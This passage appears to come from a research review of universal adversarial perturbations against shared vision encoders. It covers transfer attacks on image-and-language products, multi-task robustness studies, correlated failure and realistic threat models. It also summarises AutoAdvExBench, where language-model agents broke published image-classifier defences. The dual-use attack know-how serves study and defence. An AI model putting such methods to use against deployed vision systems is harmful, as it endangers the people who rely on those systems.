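| LLaVA | 6.2 / 29.6 | 8.9 / 24.7 | 5.3 / 31.5 | 14.8 / 40.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 7.2 / 28.6 | 9.7 / 25.7 | 3.6 / 17.6 | 6.5 / 4.0 |
| BLIP2 | 12.3 / 64.1 | 12.6 / 52.8 | 10.6 / 53.7 | 25.2 / 67.3 |

A single perturbation impaired products with different encoders, language models and tasks, although it was made without using a language model. The losses were smaller than in classification, and much smaller than under white-box attacks on single images, which cut PaliGemma's CIDEr score by 88% and BLIP-2's by 94%. X-Transfer had almost no effect on MiniGPT-4's VizWiz answers and did worse there than GD-UAP. The losses GD-UAP caused were mostly below 13%.

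OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share an encoder, and Huang and colleagues list the same image resolution for both, so the two language models receive features with essentially the same disturbance on any photograph. Their losses on question answering were similar, but OpenFlamingo lost 53.3% of its COCO caption score and LLaVA only 29.6%. The components after the encoder therefore made a large difference on captioning and little on question answering. Comparing MiniGPT-4 with BLIP2 is less controlled because they use different resolutions, and Huang and colleagues had to stretch the pattern to fit each.

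The printed X-Transfer examples suggest that the pattern sometimes replaced the scene instead of blurring it. LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 all described a book cover when given an altered photograph of a river among mountains. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that a universal pattern brings its own features, since the X-Transfer patterns contain shapes that look like buildings and lettering.

Huang and colleagues also made targeted patterns, which raise the similarity between every image and a sentence the attacker chooses, and tested them with ten sentences. When they added the chosen sentence to the list of possible labels, the nine encoders picked it for 57.2% of ImageNet pictures on average. The patterns controlled captions less well. Across the ten sentences, the word overlap between captions and target was only 11 to 18 points out of 100 on COCO, though with the target "A great white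 shark flying over a bridge", LLaVA described a city skyline as a shark flying over a city. For three of the four products, the targeted patterns lowered caption scores more than the untargeted one did.

### How closely the targets resembled the surrogates

None of the nine target encoders was in the surrogate pools, so the attacker never had a target's weights. But four of the nine had close relatives in them. The pool of 64 contained a larger version of the EVA02 target, trained on the same dataset, and two encoders trained with the same CLIPA recipe and data as another target. It also had a larger SigLIP encoder trained on the SigLIP target's dataset, and several smaller versions of the MetaCLIP target. For these four, the test resembles an attack on a new release from a family whose earlier models are public.

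The other five targets are encoders that OpenAI released. The pools included encoders of similar design, but no surrogate is listed as trained on OpenAI's dataset. Huang and colleagues report that X-Transfer beat the earlier methods on each of the nine encoders. However, the averages in the table combine both groups and probably overstate how well the attack would work on an encoder when no similar ones are public.

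OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which both run on one of the OpenAI encoders, provide a check. Even with the pool of 16, where the family resemblances are fewest, the pattern lowered OpenFlamingo's COCO caption score by 39.6% and LLaVA's by 21.0%. A universal pattern can therefore affect a product whose encoder the attacker has never had, though LLaVA kept about four fifths of its caption score.

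## Shared encoders compared with separate models

The X-Transfer pattern worked against products built on different encoders, so that result doesn't show whether sharing an encoder would have made them easier to attack. Since 2020, researchers have compared shared and separate encoders in studies of multi-task learning, which trains one encoder and several heads together. Most of these studies used white-box attacks on one image at a time, so they provide only indirect evidence about universal patterns.

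### Does training on more tasks protect a model?

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argued that it does. In their theory, a model's vulnerability is the largest change that a perturbation within the budget can cause in the average loss of its M tasks. For a small perturbation, this is proportional to the length of the average gradient of the tasks' losses with respect to the pixels. Gradients that point in unrelated directions partly cancel out. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, the theorem reduces to

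vulnerability ∝ √( (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M )

With four tasks, the value is 0.5 when the gradients are unrelated, 0.79 when their correlation is 0.5, and 1 when they are identical. The value is also 1 for a single task.

However, the derivation doesn't require the tasks to share an encoder. The gradients of four separate networks would cancel in the same way, and probably more completely, because separate networks have less in common. The theorem explains why it is hard for one perturbation to raise several losses at once, but it isn't a reason to prefer a shared encoder.

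The experiments in which only one task is attacked are more relevant here, because they compare a network trained for that task alone with one that also serves a second task. Mao and colleagues used Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs labelled for many tasks, and paired each of 11 main tasks with each of the other ten. They attacked the main task with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image to raise the loss while keeping the total change within a budget, here 4/255. Adding the second task improved the main task's score under attack in 90 of the 110 models, and the average improvement across all 110 was 10.23%. The effect varied widely. Adding segmentation improved one measure of depth under attack by 59%, while adding a shading task made another measure of depth 17% worse.

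The models were still highly vulnerable despite these gains. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the strongest attack lowered a segmentation network's mean IoU from 48.58% to 5.04%, and multi-task training raised the score under attack by only 1.2 points.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the work on 935 multi-task models, again with Taskonomy. They confirmed the earlier conclusions for budgets measured with p = 2, the case Mao and colleagues had analysed. With the more common limit on each pixel value, extra tasks gave no reliable protection at budgets above 4/255. The earlier 110 models were attacked with a budget of exactly 4/255, so the two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Ghamizi and colleagues also found that larger encoders did worse. With ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task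 models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attack targeted one task.

The next table gives some of their results for a smaller encoder, ResNet-18, under PGD at 8/255. Each figure is the relative rise in the main task's error, so 0.82 means the error grew by 82%. Surface normals are the directions surfaces face, and the edges are those where one object hides another.

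| Main task | Alone | With segmentation | With depth | With normals | With edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | – | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Depth | 5.61 | 5.74 | – | 6.88 | 6.41 |
| Normals | 10.82 | 7.43 | 9.48 | – | 9.08 |
| Edges | 22.57 | 12.93 | 19.29 | 15.16 | – |

Segmentation and depth were safer in single-task models, while normals and edges were safer with any of these partners. The figures for normals and edges do not fit Ghamizi and colleagues' statement that the single-task model was never more vulnerable. The results fit their broader conclusion better. They prove that, to a first approximation, the vulnerability a new task adds has an upper bound that depends on that task's own vulnerability and on the weakest task already in the model. If the tasks are weighted equally, the bound does not depend on how many there are.

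Some of the protection disappeared under a stronger attack. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, raised the edge detection error by a factor of about 82 in the network trained only on that task, and by factors of 135 to 172 in networks that also learned one of the partner tasks in the table. The partner tasks that had seemed to protect edge detection therefore made it more vulnerable to this attack. Ghamizi and colleagues also tried changing how much each task counts in training. In the model that also estimates depth, this cut the rise in segmentation error from 0.86 to 0.52 under ordinary PGD, but under Auto-PGD the rise was 0.92. Changing the task weights had made the gradients harder for ordinary PGD to follow without making the model much safer.

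### The same tasks on one encoder and on several

*Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Neurocomputing*, December 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues built the same tasks on fully separate encoders, one shared encoder, and partly shared networks in which some tasks branch off early.

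Zhang and colleagues also improved the attack. Earlier multi-task attacks, including the one Mao and colleagues used, raise the sum of the task losses, so they mostly damage the task with the largest gradients. Zhang and colleagues divide each task's gradient by its current loss before adding the gradients together. This gives equal weight to equal percentage increases in loss. If one task has a loss of 10 and another a loss of 0.1, a rise of 0.1 is a 1% increase for the first and a 100% increase for the second.

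The table shows the average relative performance loss across all tasks, in per cent, for attacks at a budget of 8. NYUv2 is a collection of indoor scenes with three tasks, and the reduced version of Taskonomy used here has five. Values can exceed 100 because an error can more than double.

| Attack aimed at | NYUv2, separate | NYUv2, shared | Taskonomy, separate | Taskonomy, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
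| Segmentation | 30.7 | 56.4 | 245.3 | 228.0 |
| Surface normals | 23.5 | 69.6 | 23.2 | 76.1 |
| Depth | 75.6 | 133.5 | 117.8 | 103.8 |
| Sum of all losses | 58.3 | 67.4 | 279.3 | 227.0 |
| All tasks, balanced | 87.6 | 108.6 | 270.3 | 192.9 |

On NYUv2, every attack did more damage to the shared encoder than to the separate models. Zhang and colleagues cite one attack, whose damage rose from 87.6 to 108.6 with sharing, as evidence that sharing makes models more vulnerable. On Taskonomy, that attack and three of the other four did less damage to the shared encoder. Comparing only the strongest attack they tried on each model, sharing still raised the damage from about 89 to 134 on NYUv2 and lowered it from 282 to 231 on Taskonomy. The Taskonomy average depends heavily on segmentation, since attacking that task alone accounts for most of the damage to the separate models.

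Damage also didn't rise steadily with the amount of sharing. On NYUv2, the balanced attack did the most harm (122.5) to a network with 61 million weights, close to the 64 million of the separate models and far from the 21 million of the fully shared network. The difference in size is another reason for caution, because the fully shared network had only a third as many weights as the separate models for the same tasks.

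There is clearer evidence that sharing an encoder spreads damage from one task to another. Zhang and colleagues attacked one task at a time and divided the average damage to the other tasks by the damage to the target. This ratio was higher with a fully shared encoder than with separate encoders, rising from 0.02 to 0.46 when the target was segmentation, from 0.17 to 0.53 for surface normals and from 0.08 to 0.15 for depth.

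An attacker who wants to harm only one task can avoid this spread. In *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise the loss of one chosen task without letting any other task's loss rise. Their attack gives the target a positive weight and the other tasks negative weights, which it adjusts at every step according to how much each of those tasks has suffered. They report strong damage to the chosen task on NYUv2 and Cityscapes, while the others kept their performance. In a car, such an attack could disrupt pedestrian recognition but leave the depth estimates intact, so checking them would not reveal the attack. Guo and colleagues also describe earlier work, *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (2024), that compromises "hidden" tasks through the shared features.

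### How the encoder was trained

Two products that both use shared encoders may differ greatly in vulnerability. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, ICCV 2025) compared seven self-supervised encoders with one trained on labels. All eight were ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, so the main difference was the training method. With the encoders frozen, attacks reduced performance by 46% to 57% on ImageNet classification, 51% to 60% on classification of other datasets, 73% to 78% on segmentation and 75% to 85% on detecting people.

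The study used universal perturbations only for the two kinds of classification. *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, lists the attacks, which include GD-UAP and FG-UAP. On ImageNet, the attacks lowered accuracy by 50% for the encoder trained with labels and for SwAV, a self-supervised method that groups similar images. MoCoV3, a contrastive encoder, had the smallest drop of the eight encoders, reported as 36% in one part of the paper and 38% in another.

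Differences within one family were larger. Universal perturbations lowered accuracy by 77% for MoCoV1, the first version of the method, but by only 39% for MoCoV2. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to a small extra network that MoCoV2 places after the encoder during training, but the public encoders they used differ in several ways, so they could not isolate its effect. Network design also affected the accuracy drop, though not in a consistent direction. Switching from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer increased the drop for MoCoV3 from 36% to 64%, while a larger vision transformer reduced it for DINO from 44% to 38%.

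Models remain vulnerable to universal perturbations even after developers fine-tune the shared encoder. The average drop under these perturbations was 43% after fine-tuning, compared with 49% when the encoder stayed frozen. Across encoders, vulnerability to universal perturbations on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.93 with vulnerability on other datasets after fine-tuning, compared with only 0.36 for attacks on single images. These correlations indicate which encoders are weak, but do not establish that a perturbation made on the public encoder would still work on the fine-tuned version.

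The training method made little difference to segmentation, where every encoder lost about three quarters of its score. Çağatan and colleagues infer that the attacks mainly affect the segmentation head. The attacks may also have been too strong to reveal differences between the encoders, since all eight scores fell from about 75% to below 21%. On a second detection dataset, where the attacks did less damage, the encoders differed more, with losses of 50% to 67%.

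### Correlated failure

These experiments measure average damage, which does not capture how a shared encoder affects the distribution of failures across products. In a correlated failure, many systems fail at once from one cause. Suppose ten systems each have a 0.1 probability of failing under attack. They may be separate and fail independently, or share one weakness so that all fail or none do.

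| | Separate and independent | One shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| All ten fail | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.95 | 3 |

The probability that none of the ten separate systems fails is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so the probability of at least one failure is 0.65. The expected number of failures is the same in both columns, because sharing changes only the spread of outcomes. Which arrangement is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If harm is proportional to that number, the expected harm is the same. Sharing is worse when the systems back each other up, because the backup fails with the original. But sharing is better if a single failure does nearly all the harm, as when an intruder can get past any one of ten cameras that fails, because the probability of at least one failure falls from 0.65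 to 0.1.

The figures in the table apply to an attacker who tries all ten systems. If each separate system needs its own perturbation, that takes ten times as much work as attacking the shared weakness. An attacker who can make only one perturbation would cause an expected 0.1 failures among the separate systems and one among those that share an encoder. Sharing therefore raises the expected number of failures when the attacker's effort is limited. It may also raise the 0.1 probability itself, since attackers have more reason to look for a weakness that affects ten products. However, the developer of a shared encoder may be able to fix the weakness for every task with a single repair.

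### Separate models are not independent

Real systems fall between the two columns because perturbations transfer between models. As a rough model, suppose that with probability 0.3 the ten systems either all fail or all survive, and that otherwise they fail independently. The chance that at least one fails is then 0.49, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.03. The latter is less than a third of the figure for full sharing, but 300 million times that for independent systems. Even modest transfer thus removes most of the protection against total failure that independence seems to offer.

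In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, measured how well attacks transfer between separate driving models. They used six object detectors and five networks that outline individual objects, all fine-tuned on the same road scenes. They attacked each model with PGD at 16/255 and tested all 11 on the altered images. The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding the right objects in the right places, for four of the models. Swin is a type of vision transformer.

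| Model tested | No attack | Attack on ResNet-50 detector | Attack on ResNet-50 outliner | Attack on Swin detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 8.8 | 18.4 |
| Outliner, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 10.1 |
| Detector, Swin | 31.8 | 17.0 | 20.7 | 1.5 |
| Outliner, Swin | 21.0 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 7.1 |

An attack on the ResNet-50 detector almost disabled a separate ResNet-50 network that does a different task, but the Swin detector, which does the same task as the attacked model, kept about half its score. The design of the encoder mattered more than the task. Giving each task its own copy of a popular design therefore separates the tasks much less than it appears to, especially if the copies started from the same public weights. Chen and colleagues suggest that using a different encoder design for each task may be safer than using a common one.

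Using encoders of different designs did not protect two models from an attacker who knew both. When Chen and colleagues optimised one perturbation per image against a transformer detector and a ResNet-50 outliner together, the detector's score fell from 29.8 to 0.12 and the outliner's from 19.8 to 0.37. A universal pattern would probably do less damage, because their perturbation budget was larger than in most studies of universal patterns and each perturbation had to work on only one image. Separate encoders of different designs mainly hinder attackers who know only one of the models or who depend on transfer.

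### Monoculture and the reuse of encoders

Research on the wider concern about many organisations depending on one model is mostly about hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), found that when employers all rank applicants with the same algorithm, the average quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate case by case and no unexpected shock occurs. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues examine whether shared algorithms lead to uniform outcomes, so that the same people lose out everywhere.

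Two papers give less cause for concern. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a monoculture can match a mix of algorithms by simulating it, and can do better by combining the algorithms' estimates. In its comparisons, a shared ensemble did best, a mix of separate algorithms was a close second, and an ordinary monoculture came last.

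These arguments concern accidental errors in ranking people, so they apply only partly to attacks. Combining several estimates averages out unrelated errors, but an attacker looks for errors the models share. If every firm uses the same ensemble, the attacker still needs to defeat only one system.

How much this matters for deployed vision products depends on how many of them run on the same encoders. Silva and colleagues chose CLIP and vision transformer encoders as targets because, they say, a great many applications are built on them, but they give no count. The four image-and-language products in the X-Transfer tests used only two encoders between them, although all four came from research groups.

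Sharing within a single product is easier to document, at least in research. *AurigaNet* (2026), a network for city driving, feeds one encoder's features to three heads, which find other road users, lane markings and the drivable area. Earlier networks had the same kind of design, and AurigaNet's designers give the usual reason for it, which is that one encoder saves computing time in a car. That gives manufacturers a reason to share an encoder, but these research designs don't show how many do. A count of products would have to separate those that keep a public encoder frozen from those that retrain it, because the attacks by Pulfer and colleagues lost most of their effect after full fine-tuning.

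## Attackers, access and what a fooling rate leaves out

A pattern that defeats a frozen encoder harms nobody until it gets into the inputs of products that use the encoder, however many there are. Mopuri and colleagues assumed in 2018 that an attacker could get it there, and most later studies do the same. Security researchers object that few real attackers could, and that those who could would have easier options.

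### From an attempt to harm

The expected harm from an attack on one product is a chain of probabilities multiplied by a cost:

expected harm = P(attempt) × P(access) × P(change) × P(unnoticed) × P(damage) × cost

Each probability assumes that the steps before it have succeeded:

- Attempt: someone tries the attack.
- Access: they manage to alter the model's input.
- Change: the pattern changes the model's output in the way they need.
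- Unnoticed: neither a person nor another part of the product catches the error.
- Damage: the wrong output leads to a loss.

A fooling rate estimates only P(change). If the five probabilities have invented values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, their product, the probability of damage, is 0.00027, or about 1 in 3,700. A perfect pattern would raise P(change) from 0.9 to 1, which would increase the probability of damage by a ninth. A security lapse that raised P(access) from 0.1 to 0.5 would make damage five times as likely.

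Even as an estimate of P(change), the fooling rate holds only under laboratory conditions. Experimenters add the pattern exactly, at the resolution the network expects, while a real service may resize or compress the image first. They also count any change of label as a success, but an attacker usually needs a particular kind of error. Almost any innocent label will get a banned picture past a filter, but an attacker trying to pass as an employee at a face scanner needs it to return one person's name, so the targeted fooling rate is the relevant figure in that case.

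The fooling rate can also understate the danger. A benchmark applies the pattern once to each image, but an attacker may be able to choose the image and try again. If a pattern works on 30% of images and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%.

How many tries an attacker gets depends on the product. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they report that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and the model's weights. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs.

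However, the rest of the product does not always reduce the risk, and can spread a model's error. In the same systems, vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. When one model failed to reject an invalid input, the models after it had to work on data outside the range they were designed for. These observations come from one team and lack success rates, but few other researchers have had such access.

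### Who controls the pixels

A universal perturbation has a value for every pixel, so the attacker must be able to change the whole image. Anyone who uploads a picture can do this by editing the file. An attacker could also break into the device or network that carries data from the camera to the model, or tamper with the camera's software. Someone who can get close to the camera could instead alter the light that reaches the lens.

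Evtimov and colleagues point out that anyone who can alter the pixels sent to a cloud vision service can replace the image outright. This is often simpler than adding a faint perturbation, which is useful mainly when the image still has to look like the original, usually because a person will see it too.

| Deployment | Who can change every pixel | Simpler attack | Where a faint pattern could still help |
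|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on uploaded pictures | Any user | Crop or visibly edit the picture | Viewers want the picture intact, and there are many pictures |
| Copyright check on a live stream | The person streaming | Crop the video or add a border | The check already recognises cropped copies |
| Face check in an app | A user who can feed the app false video | Show a stolen or synthetic face | Rarely |
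| Scan in a hospital's archive | Staff or an intruder | Change the written record or swap the scan | A doctor will compare the scan with the patient's earlier ones |
| Camera on a vehicle or building | Someone who has broken into the device | Send other video | A guard watches the same video |

Whether an attacker would use an adversarial perturbation depends heavily on the alternatives. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that an attacker who wants to change a cancer diagnosis would need considerably more effort to reach the scan and alter it undetected than to alter the patient's record. A clinic that sends its own scans to an insurer would already have access to them, but it could also send another patient's scan instead of altering one.

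Uploads and live streams are the most plausible settings for a universal pattern. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright check. The pirate controls every pixel but cannot substitute another video, because the audience wants to see the match. At 30 frames per second, the pirate has 33 milliseconds to compute a new perturbation for each frame, whereas adding a fixed pattern takes almost no time. But the audience will also tolerate cropping and borders, and Gilmer and colleagues note that pirates already use such tricks.

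### Attackers who do not need to hide

The boxing example is part of a wider objection. Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on defences has mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Under the usual rules, which they found in well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random image and may make only small changes to it. They ask which real attackers face such limits, and sort possible attacks by what the attacker is free to submit.

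| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image, with changes nobody can detect | No compelling example found |
| A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | Pirated sport, or intimate pictures posted to harass someone |
| Anything that looks genuine to people | A banned visitor in disguise, with guards watching |
| Anything that carries a required content | Spam or malware |
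| Anything at all | A false face shown to a stolen phone |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) looked for a real product whose attacker would have to keep the change to an image undetectable, and found no convincing example. An undetectable change can still help an attacker, who can deny it or use it for longer before anyone notices. But if that attack fails, a visible one may work.

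Their best-known example is the stop sign. Many papers describe an attacker who subtly alters a sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs also blow over in the wind.

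This objection weakens claims about defences more than it weakens the evidence that models are vulnerable. An attacker who may change each pixel by 40 can do everything that one limited to 10 can do, so if small changes fool a model often, less restricted attackers can fool it at least as often. But a defence that holds only within the small budget gives no protection against someone who puts a bag over the sign.

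The objection also applies to the word "increased" in the 2018 claim. If an attacker can already reach the same goal by cropping a video or swapping a file, a universal pattern adds risk only where those methods fail or are harder to use. A study of added risk would have to compare the attacker's chances of success with and without the pattern when those methods are also available, but the fooling rate is measured only against no attack.

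Evtimov and colleagues, working inside a company, reached much the same view. In their experience, most relevant attackers cannot make small changes to a model's input, and those who can are free to make larger ones. They did not conclude that the systems were safe, because cruder attacks seemed more likely to them and just as hard to stop.

### The record of real attacks

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against adversarial perturbations a low priority. At a conference in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no evidence of an incident caused by adversarial examples.

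They also studied a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing sites, web pages that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 phishing pages, which it passed to experts. The great majority were unlike anything in its training data. The pages in a small sample of the others used decades-old tricks.

This sample can't settle the matter, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A fully successful attack would have made the detector misclassify the page with high confidence, so the experts would never have seen it. The study is therefore good evidence that crude tricks still work, though only weak evidence that nobody uses better ones. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

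Their account of Facebook's spam detection helps explain why fooling a model may not be enough. The system has several layers, which mix machine learning with other methods, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The outer layers block attacks at scale, such as large numbers of test queries, and few events reach the innermost layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final decision draws on several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer cannot easily tell which part caught the message.

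Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that others had presented as practical or real-world attacks. Most came from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Several were academic demonstrations, and others were weaknesses that outsiders found and reported to the companies affected.

In one case, fraudsters in China stole people's photographs, animated them with deepfakes (synthetic video), passed a tax office's face check and obtained 77 million dollars with false invoices. They used other people's faces instead of perturbing images of their own, which is consistent with the argument about substitution.

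Only one of the eight cases involved a universal perturbation. It was a sound that researchers designed for an impostor to play while speaking, so that a voice-recognition system would accept the impostor. Raff and colleagues judge that the attack needs a room of known size and a fixed distance from the microphone.

None of these reviews documents a malicious use of a universal perturbation against a vision system. They may miss recent cases, because the database search is more than three years old and the sources for the eight cases date from 2021 or earlier. In the final version of their paper, published in 2025, Raff and colleagues still refer to a lack of observed adversarial attacks in the wild.

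How much we can infer from the lack of reported attacks depends on how often victims would notice and report one. If each attack has a 5% chance of being reported, the probability of no reports is 60% after ten attacks but only 0.6% after a hundred. If the chance is 0.5%, even a hundred attacks would probably go unreported. The lack of reports is therefore evidence against frequent, noticeable attacks, but little evidence against a few quiet ones.

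The chance of a report is probably low, because a perturbed picture looks normal and the result looks like an ordinary mistake by the model. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their machine-learning models. Such organisations may also be unable to recognise an attack.

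After an attack, a universal pattern is easier to find than perturbations that differ from image to image. If the value of a typical pixel varies by about 60 across unrelated photographs, averaging 400 of them reduces that variation to about 3. A fixed pattern with values near 10 does not shrink in the average, so it would start to show. An investigator would still need stored images and a reason to suspect those particular ones.

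### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who build AI products for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, later presented at the USENIX Security conference, because incident records cannot show how many products an attacker could reach. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered at least part of the anonymous questionnaire. About half had models in production, and the sample included people from healthcare, cybersecurity and the car industry.

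Outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack requires, in only 4.1% of cases. The share rises to 34.6% if access to the model is not required. Most commonly, outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs (32.8%) or had no access at all (25.1%). In another 7.4% of cases, they could submit inputs but not see the outputs.

Many black-box attacks query the target with a long series of test images. Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries that respondents allowed with the minimum that 11 published attacks needed.

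| Number of queries | Respondents who allow it (%) | Attacks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 16 | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5 | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7 | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1 | 0 |
| No limit | 16 | – |

The remaining fifth or so did not answer. Few respondents set their query limit at the number most of the attacks needed, but those with higher limits or no limit were exposed too. Grosse and colleagues conclude that all the attacks they studied are possible in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has more access than is realistic.

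A transferred universal pattern avoids the limit on queries because the attacker makes it on a surrogate model and sends the target only the finished image. This would work even on products that return no output, though the attacker might not learn whether it had succeeded. However, the success rate is lower. Raff and colleagues cite tests in realistic settings where attackers with partial knowledge succeeded 33% of the time or less, compared with 100% in the white-box case.

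Public encoders narrow that gap. In the survey, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tune models from third parties, and only 24.3% said they use none. A respondent who adds a private head to a public encoder would probably say that outsiders cannot access the model, even though anyone can download most of its weights. The 4.1% figure may therefore leave out products to which an attacker who guesses the encoder has nearly white-box access. Raff and colleagues similarly argue that networks trained on ImageNet are such common starting points in computer vision that some details of a product are easy to guess.

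Tests by Pulfer and colleagues showed that how close such a product is to white-box depends on whether the company retrained the whole encoder or only adapted it lightly. The survey did not separate these two cases.

The survey also did not separate vision from other uses of AI. More than half of the respondents worked with inputs of at most 1,000 numbers, far fewer than a photograph contains. The answers were self-reported and came mainly from Europe and North America. Each respondent counted once, regardless of how many people used their product, so the percentages describe practitioners' projects better than the public's exposure.

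### Ready-made patterns and cheaper skill

The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients is less reassuring for universal perturbations, because one person can compute a pattern that many others reuse. Someone with little skill can download a pattern that Mopuri and colleagues published and add it to a thousand files without computing gradients or querying the model. This makes the attack more like the simple tactics that Apruzzese and colleagues describe.

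*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies systems that detect intruders from network traffic, supports the comparison. It repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, and describes "blind" changes, made without knowledge of the model, as the most practical attacks. A transferred universal pattern is also blind in this sense. Part of the paper's reassurance applies poorly to images, because measurements of network traffic constrain one another, while an attacker can change pixels almost independently.

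Reusing a perturbation can also help the defender. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack that does not adapt to the defender's model produces a fixed kind of input, so a defender who moves second can collect examples and train on them. A published pattern is an extreme case because the defender can download it too. This training helps only against patterns the defender has seen, and many different patterns can fool the same network.

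Adapting an attack to a particular product still takes expertise, but language models may be making it easier. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model agent could defeat published defences for image classifiers without human help. For each defence, the agent received the paper and code and had to produce images that fooled the protected classifier. The benchmark has 51 defences taken from researchers' own code and 24 rewritten as teaching exercises.

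An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The best agent on the real defences defeated 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Carlini and colleagues attribute the lower scores on real defences to the difficulty of working with messy research code. The scores date from March 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are best treated as a lower bound on what agents can do now.

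The test was harder than many real attacks because most products don't have a special defence for an agent to defeat. But the agent also had the target's code and could submit any pixels it liked, which made its task easier. Making attack skills easier to acquire raises P(attempt) and perhaps P(change), but it does not give anyone control of a hospital's archive or a car's camera unless the same tools also help attackers break into those systems.

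Nobody has a good measure of what an attacker's skill costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, knowledge of phishing helped more than knowing how to attack a neural network. The teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries, respectively.

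### How rare an attack can be and still matter

Raff and colleagues turn the question of frequency into a calculation. They define risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and ask when a company should accept a less accurate model in return for one that resists attack. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of predictions that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the company gives up. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that none succeeds on the robust one. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

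z = p × A

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of predictions, a robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. That limit falls to 0.43 points if the attack works only 45% of the time, which is GD-UAP's average on networks it was not made for. Robust models usually lose more accuracy than that and cost more to train, so Raff and colleagues advise most companies against them.

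The result changes when errors caused by attackers cost more than ordinary ones. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake. An honest borrower may repay it, while a fraudster moves the money out of reach. If an attacker's error costs k times as much as an ordinary error, their starting equation gives

z = kpA / (kp + 1 − p)

With k = 100 and attacks still at 1% of predictions, the company could lose 48 points of accuracy and break even. If attacks make up one prediction in 100,000, it would break even at a loss of less than a tenth of a point. The advice therefore depends on attacks being rare, and the incident records show only that noticed attacks are rare.

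Raff and colleagues rate evasion by attackers with partial or minimal knowledge as realistic, despite their paper's title. They call only white-box evasion impractical, and they add in the 2025 version that these ratings are for an average company and may not hold for a particular target. They recommend robust models for governments, banks, and successful suppliers of models that other companies build into their products. The developer of a widely used encoder can belong to the last group.

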